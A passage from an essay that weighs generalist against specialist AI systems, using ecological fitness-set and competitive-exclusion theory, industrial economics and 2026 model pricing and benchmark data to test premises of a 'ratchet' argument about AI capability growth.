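In the 1960s, the ecologist Richard Levins worked out when one generalist should beat several specialists. He plotted each possible design on a graph, with its fitness in one environment on the horizontal axis and its fitness in another on the vertical, and called these points the fitness set. The answer depends mostly on whether the outer edge of the set bulges outward or curves inward between the two best specialists.

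Suppose there are two kinds of task, A and B. One specialist scores 1.0 on A and 0.4 on B, and the other does the reverse. On a plot of the two scores, a straight line between the specialists passes through 0.7 on both tasks. A generalist that scores 0.8 on both lies outside that line, so the boundary of achievable scores bulges outward and a system can be broad while losing little performance on each task. If the generalist scores only 0.65 on both, it lies inside the line, and being broad means losing a lot of performance.

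If each system has to take whatever tasks arrive, its average score decides the outcome. When a fraction *p* of the tasks are of kind A, the A specialist averages:

*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.6*p*

This is below 0.8 whenever *p* is under two-thirds. Likewise, the B specialist averages less than 0.8 whenever *p* is over one-third. The better generalist therefore wins if each kind of task makes up more than a third of the work, and loses to a specialist if either kind makes up more than two-thirds. The weaker generalist never wins, because one of the specialists averages at least 0.7 whatever the mix.

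Levins also showed that timing matters. Suppose all the tasks are of kind A in one round and of kind B in the next, and each round multiplies a system's numbers by its score. Over two rounds, either specialist's numbers change by a factor of 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40, and the weaker generalist's by a factor of 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42. (Scaling up all the scores would not change the ranking.) The weaker generalist beats both specialists because it never has a very bad round. But a lineage that produced both specialists in equal numbers every round would average 0.7 each round and do better than the generalist, at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A developer could do the same by keeping a range of narrow products.

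If somebody sends each task to the system that does it best, both specialists score 1.0 on everything they receive, and even the better generalist gets no work. If whoever assigns the tasks picks the right specialist only a fraction *r* of the time, the specialists average 0.4 + 0.6*r*, which is better than 0.8 only when *r* is above two-thirds. So the case for the generalist depends on how much performance a system loses by being broad, how mixed the work is, and how hard it is to match tasks with specialists.

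### Exclusion and experiments

Another ecological idea, competitive exclusion, is often taken to mean that competition favors specialists. The biologist Georgii Gause developed it in the 1930s, and Garrett Hardin named it in 1960. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) summarizes it this way: two species with identical niches cannot coexist, so one dies out or shifts to a different niche. The warblers Robert MacArthur studied are a classic example of species that reduce competition by dividing resources.

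Exclusion explains why surviving competitors differ, but it doesn't imply that they are narrow. A generalist that was best at every task would exclude all the specialists. Specialists exclude generalists only when, for every task, some specialist does it better and can get the work.

Rees Kassen reviewed laboratory tests of these ideas in *The experimental evolution of specialists, generalists, and the maintenance of diversity* (2002). The populations tested, mostly microbes, tended to evolve into specialists in constant conditions and generalists in changing ones. In one experiment, Xavier Reboud and Graham Bell grew a single-celled alga in the light, where it can photosynthesize, and in the dark, where it has to live on a chemical in the water. Lines kept in one condition became specialized for it, and lines that alternated between the two became generalists.

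In several of the experiments Kassen reviewed, generalists did about as well in each condition as the specialists. Breadth may therefore reduce performance less than the proverb "jack of all trades, master of none" implies, at least over the few hundred generations such experiments usually last. A specialist may also be bad at other things only because mutations have ruined abilities it wasn't using. Breadth inherently limits performance only if the changes that improve one ability directly harm another.

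These results support a conditional version of the fourth premise. Competition favored breadth when the demands on each lineage varied, as it did among the Core War programs that faced many different opponents. Equally intense competition favored narrowness when the demands stayed the same.

### The size of the market and the cost of coordination

Economists reached similar conclusions about people. Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) begins with a workshop where ten people divided the steps of making pins and produced 48,000 a day. One untrained person working alone could not have made 20. Smith argued that the size of the market limits this division of labor. A farmer in the Scottish Highlands had to be butcher, baker and brewer for the household, because there were too few neighbors to keep a full-time baker busy.

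George Stigler applied the idea to industries in 1951. Firms in a young industry do most things themselves, because no outside supplier could sell enough of any one part or service to survive. Specialist suppliers take over as the industry grows, and if it later shrinks, firms take the work back.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a company spends $50,000 adapting a small model to one task, and each use of that model saves a cent compared with a general one. The company must use the model five million times to recover its money. A bank that classifies a million messages a month would do that in five months, but a village clinic may never do it. If a better general model eliminates the savings after three months, even the bank loses $20,000. A general model is therefore the better choice unless the job is large and stable.

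Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that the difficulty of coordinating specialists often limits specialization more than market size does. Specialists must communicate, trust one another's work and fit the pieces together, which gets harder as more people are involved. A large city, for example, has many pediatricians with much the same skills, even though it has enough patients for them to divide the field more finely.

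For AI agents, even a small error rate in handing over work can cancel the gains from specialization. Suppose a job has five steps. A generalist completes each step correctly 97% of the time, so it completes the whole job 0.97⁵ = 86% of the time. Five specialists each succeed 99% of the time but must hand the work over four times. If each handover succeeds 98% of the time, the team completes 0.99⁵ × 0.98⁴ = 88% of jobs, more than the generalist. If each handover succeeds 97% of the time, the team completes only 84%, fewer than the generalist.

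Better communication between agents should therefore make specialization more attractive. Growth in the amount of work AI does should have the same effect, because more tasks become common enough to justify building a specialist. Both trends count against the fourth premise, although faster turnover of tasks and models would support it.

### Identical learners that split up

Li tested whether competition alone can turn identical learners into specialists. Li ran 30 trials on each of six real datasets, including cryptocurrency prices, weather and New York taxi trips. Each trial had eight learners and lasted 500 rounds. Li divided each dataset into four or six conditions, such as rising, falling, flat and volatile markets. In each round, every learner received the current condition and chose one of five prediction methods, and only the learner with the best result updated its beliefs.

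Li measured specialization with an index based on how a learner's preferences were spread over the conditions:

specialization = 1 − *H*/log *R*

Here *R* is the number of conditions and *H* is the entropy of the preferences, which is highest when they are evenly spread. A learner with no preference scores 0, and one whose preference is entirely for a single condition scores 1. Preferences of 82%, 6%, 6% and 6% give a score of about 0.52.

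The learners averaged 0.75, compared with 0.13 for learners that chose methods at random. But the main version of the experiment gave learners a bonus for doing well in the condition they already preferred, which rewards specialization directly. Without the bonus, the average was 0.33, still well above the random score, and Li concludes that competition is enough to produce specialists. A learner that happened to win a few early rounds in rising markets became better at predicting them, won more of them and increased its lead.

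The design contributes a lot to this result. Letting only the winner learn stops the others from catching up, and Li expects softer competition to weaken the effect. The learners also lost nothing by being versatile, because each kept a separate record of how well every method worked in every condition. One learner could have mastered all of them if it had won often enough.

Li reports that the specialized populations performed 26.5% better than populations in which every learner used the single best method. Learners in the second group could never change methods, so the result doesn't show whether specialists beat a generalist. In Li's figures for cryptocurrency, the best single method averages 0.625 across the four conditions if they are equally common. A learner that switched to the best method for each condition would average 0.825, or 32% more. Li acknowledges that the study doesn't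 compare the specialists with a learner that can switch.

The experiment is still relevant to markets where companies gain experience only by winning customers. A company that happens to win hospital customers early gets hospital data, improves at hospital work and wins more hospitals, even if its model began as general as its competitors' models. The effect would be weaker where companies can buy data, copy rivals or learn from failed bids.

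### A generalist in a market of agents

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) set up a market among language-model agents. Each agent had instructions for when and how to act, a fixed bid and some money. At each step, the highest bidder among the agents ready to act took control and paid its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent to act collected the reward for the finished task. An agent could therefore earn money by leaving the work in a state that others would pay to take over. Agents also paid rent. Bankrupt agents disappeared, and new ones started with modified versions of existing agents' instructions.

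One experiment used questions about company filings, with 30 tasks for training and 20 for testing. Most agents could use only one of the four research tools. The researchers then added a generalist that could use all four, to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly around the 11th and 12th tasks, then fell back to a single agent. Two groups of specialists, one for searching official filings and one for searching the web, grew to between five and eight agents each.

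Qi and colleagues explain this by comparing how the instructions evolved. The specialist for filings learned to check the exact company, filing type and fiscal year, while the generalist's instructions became a list of broad cautions about completeness, consistent accounting and verification. Qi and colleagues conclude that the market rewards agents that are "locally precise, not globally omnibus".

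This explanation is plausible but untested, and the setup favored specialists. They began with roles that matched the available tools and worked in a shared workspace, which made handovers easy. New agents automatically bid slightly more than their rivals, so a group that frequently reproduced kept gaining control. A group's size also doesn't measure how much useful work it did. Most importantly for the fourth premise, every agent ran on the same unchanging general model. The test compared broad and narrow instructions, so it is evidence about narrow uses of a general model, not about whether narrow models would win.

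The market of specialists also did not always beat one agent doing everything. On the finance questions, the market averaged 52.5% against 45% for a single agent with all the tools, but with 20 test questions that is a difference of one or two answers. On competition mathematics, the market's best run with a small Llama model scored 57.0%, above the 51.9% reported for that model working alone, but its runs averaged 43.9%.

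In the same system's science tasks, selection made one role broader. An early successful answer to a physics problem took ten steps and five roles, with a separate agent repeatedly checking the calculations. Descendants of the agent that did the calculations gradually took on the checking. A later answer to a problem about purifying proteins took three steps and earned full marks, although the checking agents were still available, but some later problems still needed ten steps. The broader agent's habits, such as counting equations against unknowns, developed on cosmology, chemistry and pharmacology problems and seemed to help on a later spectroscopy problem. Qi and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the instructions caused these successes, but the case suggests that a market can merge roles as well as divide them.

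### The case for specialized AI

The best-known proposal for a world of specialized AI is Comprehensive AI Services, from *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of specialized services, while many writers at the time imagined a single agent with its own goals. One service would develop new ones, so the collection as a whole could learn to do anything a single superintelligent agent could do.

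In Drexler's proposal, a system can be general even if its parts are not. AI has since developed only partly as he proposed. Companies sell AI as many separate services, and AI increasingly helps build AI, but most of those services run on a few broad language models, which his proposal did not require.

Researchers at NVIDIA challenge this reliance on broad models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They object to the custom of sending every request an agent makes to one large general model, though many requests are as simple as picking a tool or filling in a form. A survey, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), likewise recommends small models for most of an agent's work and large ones for the hardest cases. It argues that the slow part of such systems is often coordinating steps and moving data, which broad knowledge does little to speed up.

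Neither paper predicts that general models will disappear. In its summary of the argument, NVIDIA, which also sells tools for building small models, reserves large models for work that requires their breadth. Small models aren't necessarily narrow, either. In *When Smaller Models Win* (2026), republished by O'Reilly, Sruly Rosenblat points to models that fit on one consumer graphics card and score well on general tests without specialization. A shift toward small models would lower the capability of the typical system at a given time, but that system could still be fairly general.

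In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue that a system with limited resources will do better on a few tasks than on many. They cite "negative transfer", where training on one task makes a model worse at another because the two compete for the same parts of the network. Their main example of successful specialization is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would match a specialist at either.

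They also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem is less damaging to general AI than it sounds, because it covers all conceivable problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. The tasks people pay for share much structure, such as language, arithmetic and cause and effect, so one model can be good at all of them.

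The ideal system Goldfeder and colleagues describe is also general in one sense. It could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot, and it would be measured by how quickly it learns. Since general capability includes handling new tasks, such a fast learner would be a generalist even if each finished product were narrow. AlphaZero is a small example, because its single learning method produced a separate network for each game.

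Biology offers a reason to expect general systems with simple parts. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin et al., 2024) discusses major evolutionary transitions, in which separate organisms combine into a larger individual, as cells did in the first animals. These parts divide the labor and often become simpler over time. Intelligent parts may be more useful to the whole, but simpler parts are easier to control. If AI agents came to compete as groups, the groups could become more capable while their members became less so.

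### The case for general models

Generalists may beat specialists partly because skills transfer. A model that learns to follow a long argument in law can apply some of that skill to medicine. Training on many subjects can therefore improve performance on each of them, which makes the edge of the fitness set bulge outward. Negative transfer, where learning one task hurts performance on another, pushes the edge inward. The shape therefore depends on which tasks a model combines and how much capacity it has.

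Sharing also saves money. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that there are 200 kinds of task and that training a useful narrow model for each from scratch would cost $2 million, or $400 million in all. Training one general model for $100 million and adapting it to each task for $50,000 would cost $110 million in total. The cheapest way to make many specialists may therefore be to make one generalist first. Competition would then favor narrow products in each market, built on a broad model.

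New tasks also keep appearing, and nobody can train a specialist for a task that hasn't been defined. In Rosenblat's article, Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla says that general models make particular sense early in a company's life, when it is still working out what problem it is solving. Once the problem is settled, a specialist may take over. This resembles Stigler's distinction between young and mature industries, and suggests that generalists will keep an advantage as long as new uses for AI appear faster than old ones settle.

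General models seem to perform worse when they are used broadly. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten language models both in tests built for one domain and in a general-agent setting. Most did worse in the general setting, with average drops of 10 to 30%. The models date from 2025, so the size of the drop may have changed. Like the finance experiment, this result supports using general models for narrow rather than broad purposes, but it is not direct evidence for narrow models.

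### General and domain-specific models compared

Generalists beat specialists in some direct comparisons and lose in others. On a science test described in *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3% and four science-specialized models averaged 25.0%. The best specialist scored 29.0%. The questions require models to combine scientific knowledge with images of experimental evidence, which may explain why familiarity with scientific terms wasn't enough.

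Averages like these don't separate the effect of specialization from the effects of model size, age and training. Scores vary widely even among general models. On an astronomy test in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.67 and Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller general model, scored 0.39. A specialist built on an older or smaller model could easily lose for reasons unrelated to its specialization.

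A fairer test compares a specialist with the general model it came from. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for UltraMedical, a medical version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. UltraMedical did worse than its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialized terms. Medical training had made the model rely too heavily on the components that respond to jargon, without reorganizing its knowledge. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) also notes a lack of conclusive evidence that medical models consistently beat general ones in daily clinical practice.

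Specialists do much better when the task is fixed and examples are plentiful. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), models with fewer than a billion parameters learned to identify how two things mentioned in a text are related. They scored 0.88 on a standard test with nine types of relation, while far larger frontier models scored 0.70. But the frontier models had received no training examples for the task, so part of the gap may reflect the specialists' familiarity with the test's categories. The researchers did not test the specialists outside their own domains.

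The strongest recent result for specialization is in *FrontierMat* (2026). Chen, Huang and colleagues wrote 330 multiple-choice problems based on materials research, most of which asked a model to predict what an experiment had found. A general Qwen model with 35 billion parameters scored 36.7%. After further training, mainly on 2.1 million papers about materials, it scored 55.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, too close to the specialized model's score to show that either was better.

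The specialist gained this without getting worse overall at other things. Its average on six general tests rose from 79.0% to 79.8%, though it fell 2.3 points on one. About a fifth of the extra training text was general material. In Levins's terms, the original model was inside the edge of its fitness set, so it could improve in one direction without giving up much in another. The Qwen model got much worse at general questions after learning to plan with tools, perhaps because it was closer to that edge or because its developers were less careful.

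Two features of the study favored the specialist. The team that built the specialist also built the test, and it used the weaknesses other models showed on the test to design the specialist's training, though that training included none of the test problems. The models also had to answer without tools, so GPT-6 Astra couldn't look up the papers the specialist had studied. On an older materials test, the specialist improved by 14 points but remained slightly below the best published score.

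Chen and colleagues' specialist also depended on general models. It started as a general model, and a stronger model helped decide which training texts were most useful. If most specialists are made this way, demand for them also creates demand for better general models, and each improvement in the general model gives every specialist maker a better starting point. This link would weaken if training a narrow model from scratch worked as well for less money. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a model trained only on 60,000 artificial examples from one branch of mechanical engineering. The researchers did not compare it with a general model adapted to the same examples, and they call how the two would compare an open question.

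## When AI markets pay for more capability

Before a general model can be turned into a specialist, someone has to pay for the general model. The third premise of the ratchet argument is that the benefit of further capability keeps exceeding its cost. For a company selling AI, that benefit is mostly extra revenue, though some AI funders have other goals. For such a company, the premise holds only while customers will pay enough extra for a better system to cover the cost of developing and running it. Economists have studied when customers in other industries pay enough extra for better products to cover their cost.

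### Spending that wins a whole market

A few giants dominate some industries, while others have many small firms. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) and *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) that this difference depends largely on how many customers a firm can win by outspending its rivals on quality.

Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on a product. A firm that makes a clearly better version gains an extra 10% of the market and keeps half of the extra revenue after running costs. The improvement earns the firm $5 billion a year, so it can afford to spend up to that much on it. If the market doubles, so does that limit. In what Sutton called escalation, rivals have to match the spending or leave, so market growth leads to more spending per firm and not necessarily to more firms.

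If the same $100 billion is divided among 20 equal markets, and an improvement for one is useless in the others, the same 10% gain is worth only $250 million a year. Firms then do better by making different products for different buyers, which Sutton called proliferation. His example was the flowmeter, which measures how fast a liquid or gas moves through a pipe. Flowmeter makers do a lot of research, but different technologies suit different uses, so no firm can win the whole market with one excellent design.

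A general AI model looks like a case for escalation, because an improvement in reasoning can win customers in law, medicine and programming at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has accounts that fit this prediction. Herrera and Kahn (2026) report in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research on future models. The research spending was about 60% of revenue and four times the amount spent on serving customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's total spending on computing has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

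Sutton, however, uses "quality" to mean anything that makes buyers willing to pay more. Much of the escalation in his 1991 book was in food and drink industries, where firms competed by spending more on advertising. AI companies could likewise escalate their spending on sales staff, security features or speed. Escalation favors general capability only as long as general capability wins customers across the market.

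### How much competition is best for innovation

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared British industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later inventors cited them. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

They explained this with a model of two firms that are either level or one step apart. Suppose the firm ahead earns 10 and the one behind earns nothing. Two level firms earn 4 each if competition is soft, but only 1 each if it is fierce, because they undercut each other. A level firm that moves ahead therefore gains 6 under soft competition and 9 under fierce competition, so fiercer competition encourages it to innovate. A firm that is behind gains 4 by catching up under soft competition but only 1 under fierce competition, so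 fiercer competition discourages it from innovating.

Which effect dominates depends on how much time firms spend evenly matched. When competition is weak, evenly matched firms feel little pressure to pull ahead and tend to stay matched, so a little more competition speeds up innovation. Fierce competition soon leads one firm to pull ahead, and the other then has little reason to catch up.

The leading AI firms were nearly level in 2026. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. According to the economic model, firms in that position have a strong reason to get ahead. For a firm several steps behind, catching up may lead only to a price war.

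The theory is a rough guide. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis with American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation, with no rise at low levels of competition. In the British team's model, the other firm can always copy the leader's previous technology for free. A second step would add nothing to the lead, so the leader never innovates, but AI leaders keep innovating. Still, the theory gives a reason to doubt that more competition always means faster progress, which people making the ratchet claim usually assume.

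### Buyers who have enough

Buyers can also stop caring about an improvement. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen described desktop computer makers' move from 5.25-inch disk drives to 3.5-inch ones, although the larger drives held more data and cost less per megabyte. Both sizes held enough data for desktop users, so buyers started choosing drives for their small size. Christensen argued that once products do enough, buyers typically compare them on reliability, then convenience, then price.

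The price of the last few points of performance gives an idea of how satisfied AI buyers would have to be with their current model to stop upgrading. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Luna, Terra and Sol, and compared Sol with Claude Fable 5. Sol cost $1.04 per task. The other costs below are calculated from the firm's rounded comparisons with Sol.

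| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Extra cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | about $0.21 | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | about $0.52 | $0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 | $0.13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | about $3.10 | about $2.10 |

The last index point costs about 16 times as much as each of the four before it. Part of that jump comes from a difference between two companies' prices, and index points don't measure value to the customer. One more point might let a model finish a job no other model can. But a customer whose work Luna already does well would pay about 15 times as much for Fable 5 and gain little.

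Some companies reached this conclusion in 2026 after seeing their bills. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that a consultant told Axios about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. According to ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), companies that had competed to use more AI began to look for the cheapest model that could finish the job. Mike Saeks of Cursor, which makes a programming tool, compared using top models for simple work to "driving a Lamborghini to go to the grocery store". Cursor has a commercial interest in this view because it sells a cheaper model of its own.

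Some buyers consider more than price. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 decision makers in which 55% judged AI by productivity gains and 51% by cost reduction. A more capable model may be the best way to increase productivity.

### Copying the leader

Rivals can copy a better model for much less than its developer spent building it. One method is distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the outputs of an expensive one. The economist Brad DeLong argues in *Is Anthropic Making Money?* that distillation and competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will erase any lead within months. He expects selling language models to become a commodity business in which nobody makes a fortune.

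The length of a lead matters because a developer has to recover its investment while customers still have a reason to pay extra. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month in extra profit until rivals match it. A one-year lead would bring in $6 billion and recover the investment, but with a four-month lead the developer would earn only $2 billion and would have done better to wait and copy someone else.

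More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). So customers move to better models quickly, but a model has only a short time to earn back its development costs.

Imitation can nevertheless make firms innovate faster. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. A company therefore can't profit for long from one level of capability, and has to build better models or sell something else, such as integration with customers' software. Imitation also keeps firms nearly level, and Aghion and colleagues found that firms have the strongest reason to pull ahead when they are nearly level. Imitation slows innovation only when firms' leads are too short to earn the money to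 pay for the next model.

Developers are trying to lengthen their leads. Forkast reports that Anthropic made distillation harder in 2026 by preventing new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation with its models. Technical barriers won't help against a company that builds strong models itself and gives them away. An analyst points out in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that Nvidia can do this because it mainly sells chips. Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model in October 2026. The analyst Nick Patience argues in *Patience on AI* (2026) that open-weight models can limit what other companies charge without winning much of the market, because customers can threaten to switch to them.

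### Cheaper at every level, except the top

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed test score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The rate varies a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the expected cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold a year on another.

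*The Price of Progress* finds that running the best models became more expensive each year, even as any fixed level of performance became cheaper. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Both trends fit a market in which some buyers will pay a premium for the best system, but almost nobody will pay a premium for last year's best system.

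The premium for greater capability can disappear within weeks. In September, GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for the lead at about 40% of Fable's cost per task. In November, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's overall score at about 15% of Astra's cost. If the two comparisons can be combined, Sol matched September's leaders at about 6% of Fable's cost (0.40 × 0.15).

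By then the companies were competing openly on cost. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) describes one week in September when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all released models advertised as good value. OpenAI said its new GPT-6 Sol and Luna halved the cost to top business customers. Anthropic said Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5, and later repeated the claim in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the claim as one of the few concrete product figures in the filing. A company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus, so the figure deserves more trust than an advertisement, but Anthropic still chose which tasks to count.

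Chen Le (2026), in the Chinese article *Silicon Valley's Top Siblings Are Still Telling the Most Expensive Story*, reports that Opus's price fell by 20%. If both figures are right, the rest of the saving came from using about a quarter fewer tokens per task (0.60/0.80 = 0.75). The price cut lowers Anthropic's income per token, while the lower token use is a technical improvement. Chen also reports that the average price businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68. This average also falls when customers move to cheaper models, so it doesn't measure price cuts alone.

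AI developers were still competing on capability as well as cost. In June 2026, Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that Anthropic would prioritize its programming agent's efficiency over its capability in the near term. Anthropic did cut costs, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in the same month as Opus 5.5, scored six points higher on Artificial Analysis's index than OpenAI's previous best model. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. Models without that training gained 6 points a year.

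### Who does the work and who gets the money

Customers can divide their work among several models through routing, in which software sends each piece of work to the cheapest model likely to do it well. Google's Gemini agent, released in October 2026, chooses models this way. Cursor estimated that building a web browser from scratch would cost a little over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone, and $1,339 with the work divided between its own Composer model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The estimate covers one job and comes from a company that sells the cheaper arrangement, but it shows how a strong model could still be used for the part of a job that needs it while its developer loses most of the revenue.

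When developers route work among AI models, a model's share of the work can differ from its share of the revenue. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue measured both in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to many companies' models. Closed models, which only their owners can run or license, accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. On average, a token from a closed model therefore brought in about six times as much revenue as one from an open model.

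OpenRouter had different leaders by volume and by spending in September 2026. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese open-weight model, ranked first by volume after its use rose 172% in a week, according to Mills. The top two companies by spending were both American. Chen reports that developers had spent more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's for 133 weeks in a row, until OpenAI overtook Anthropic in the week of September 7.

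Both can be true because the prices are so different. In July, about 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so DeepSeek had to sell 57 times as many words to earn the same amount. If those were the only two models in a market and V4-Pro produced 90% of the words, 86% of the earnings would still go to Anthropic.

These figures support the claim that companies with flagship models take most of the money. They don't establish some commentators' stronger claim that the flagship models themselves still do. Those companies also sell cheaper models, and neither OpenRouter's spending data nor Anthropic's revenue by model age shows how much each tier earned. OpenRouter is also an unusual market. Its users can switch models by editing a few lines of code, and many large companies buy directly from developers or through cloud providers.

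Large companies switch more slowly because they have to repeat security reviews and rebuild their procedures. Chen cites data from Ramp, which tracks business spending, showing that 43.8% of the American businesses it covers were paying Anthropic and 39.8% were paying OpenAI, even after OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic on OpenRouter. These percentages count customers rather than spending, and the top 1% of each company's customers provide about 80% of its business revenue. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a report for investors, estimates that leads on tests halve in six to twelve months but says that switching costs last. If so, a company can keep its customers for a while without the best model, which weakens the link between capability and success.

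Anthropic treats cheaper alternatives as a serious risk in its prospectus. According to Herrera and Kahn, it warns investors that it may have to reduce its prices and that many customers can use less or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, and it must pay much of that regardless of customer demand. It has been offering discounts to customers who agree to minimum spending over several years. Companies list every plausible danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings don't show that Anthropic expects to lose its customers.

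Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing more slowly than before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown largely to rivals' models having become better in practice, along with complaints about several versions of Opus. That suggests customers were still responding to relative capability. But he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip and concerns over how Fable retains data, and rivals were cutting their prices too.

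### Work that rewards the best system

A better model is easiest to justify where mistakes are expensive. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) estimates that completing a typical business task costs $2.56 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $5.83 with the cheapest model, including the cost of the time people spend dealing with failures. These figures depend heavily on how long each failure takes to handle. A worker can discard a bad email draft in seconds, but a wrong entry in a company's accounts could take days to find. The cheapest model could therefore cost less overall for work where failures are obvious and harmless.

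Long jobs also reward reliability, because an error at any step can ruin the result. Suppose one model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and another 99%. The better model finishes a ten-step job 99% of the time and the other 90%. For a hundred steps, the figures are 90% and 37%. For a thousand, the better model succeeds 37% of the time and the other almost never. The same improvement is worth more as the job gets longer, so the benefit of capability can stay high as long as customers keep handing over longer jobs.

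The calculation assumes that nobody catches the errors. If a program can test each step, a cheap model can try again until it passes. If each attempt is right 90% of the time, failures are independent, and the test catches every mistake, a much weaker model can reach 99.9% reliability per step with three attempts (1 − 0.1³). Programming often allows such tests, but legal advice and business strategy seldom do. Retrying also helps less when a model lacks the knowledge it needs, because it will tend to fail in the same way each time.

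Buyers who compete directly with an opponent have another reason to want the most capable system. A trading firm's profit, or the safety of a computer network, depends on how its system compares with the opponent's, so there may be no level of capability that is good enough. The investor Tomasz Tunguz speculates in *Jevons to Veblen* that the strongest models could sell at a high premium because companies will compete for access to them, but his article relied on rumored prices for an unreleased model. The argument also applies only to some work, since an accurate payroll stays accurate when a competitor buys a better model.

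The best general model may not be the best choice, even in a contest. John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor (2026), in the Financial Times column *Do Smaller AI Models Threaten the Big Technology Companies?*, describe a project at the investment firm Bridgewater. With written instructions from the firm's experts, a model reached just under 80% accuracy. Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines then trained an open-weight Qwen model on how the firm's investors worked through problems. It reached 85%, made almost 30% fewer errors than the leading general models and cost one-fourteenth as much. Both companies had an interest in the project looking good, but the advantage could plausibly last because Bridgewater's methods are secret and general models can't learn them from public data.

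The column also describes a case where specialization gave no lasting lead. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, and Fireworks AI improved a cheap Chinese model by about 40% on legal tasks, bringing it level with leading models at one-eleventh of the cost. Days before they published the result, Anthropic released a new Opus model that took back the lead on the same tests. A law firm that needed only the earlier level of performance still saved money with the specialized model, but one that wanted the best had to return to the general model.

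These two projects show how the market could move from Sutton's escalation toward proliferation. If most valuable work depended on private knowledge, improving a general model would win fewer customers, and its developer would have less money to spend on the next improvement. Escalation would continue if new general models kept overtaking the specialists, as happened to Harvey.

Much ordinary office work probably rewards neither. Anthropic's business users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, according to Rijo. Some may be new to the tools or unable to get permission for larger projects, but many probably ask for summaries, drafts and simple research, where they would hardly notice the difference between a good model and the best one.

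### When the cheap model keeps improving

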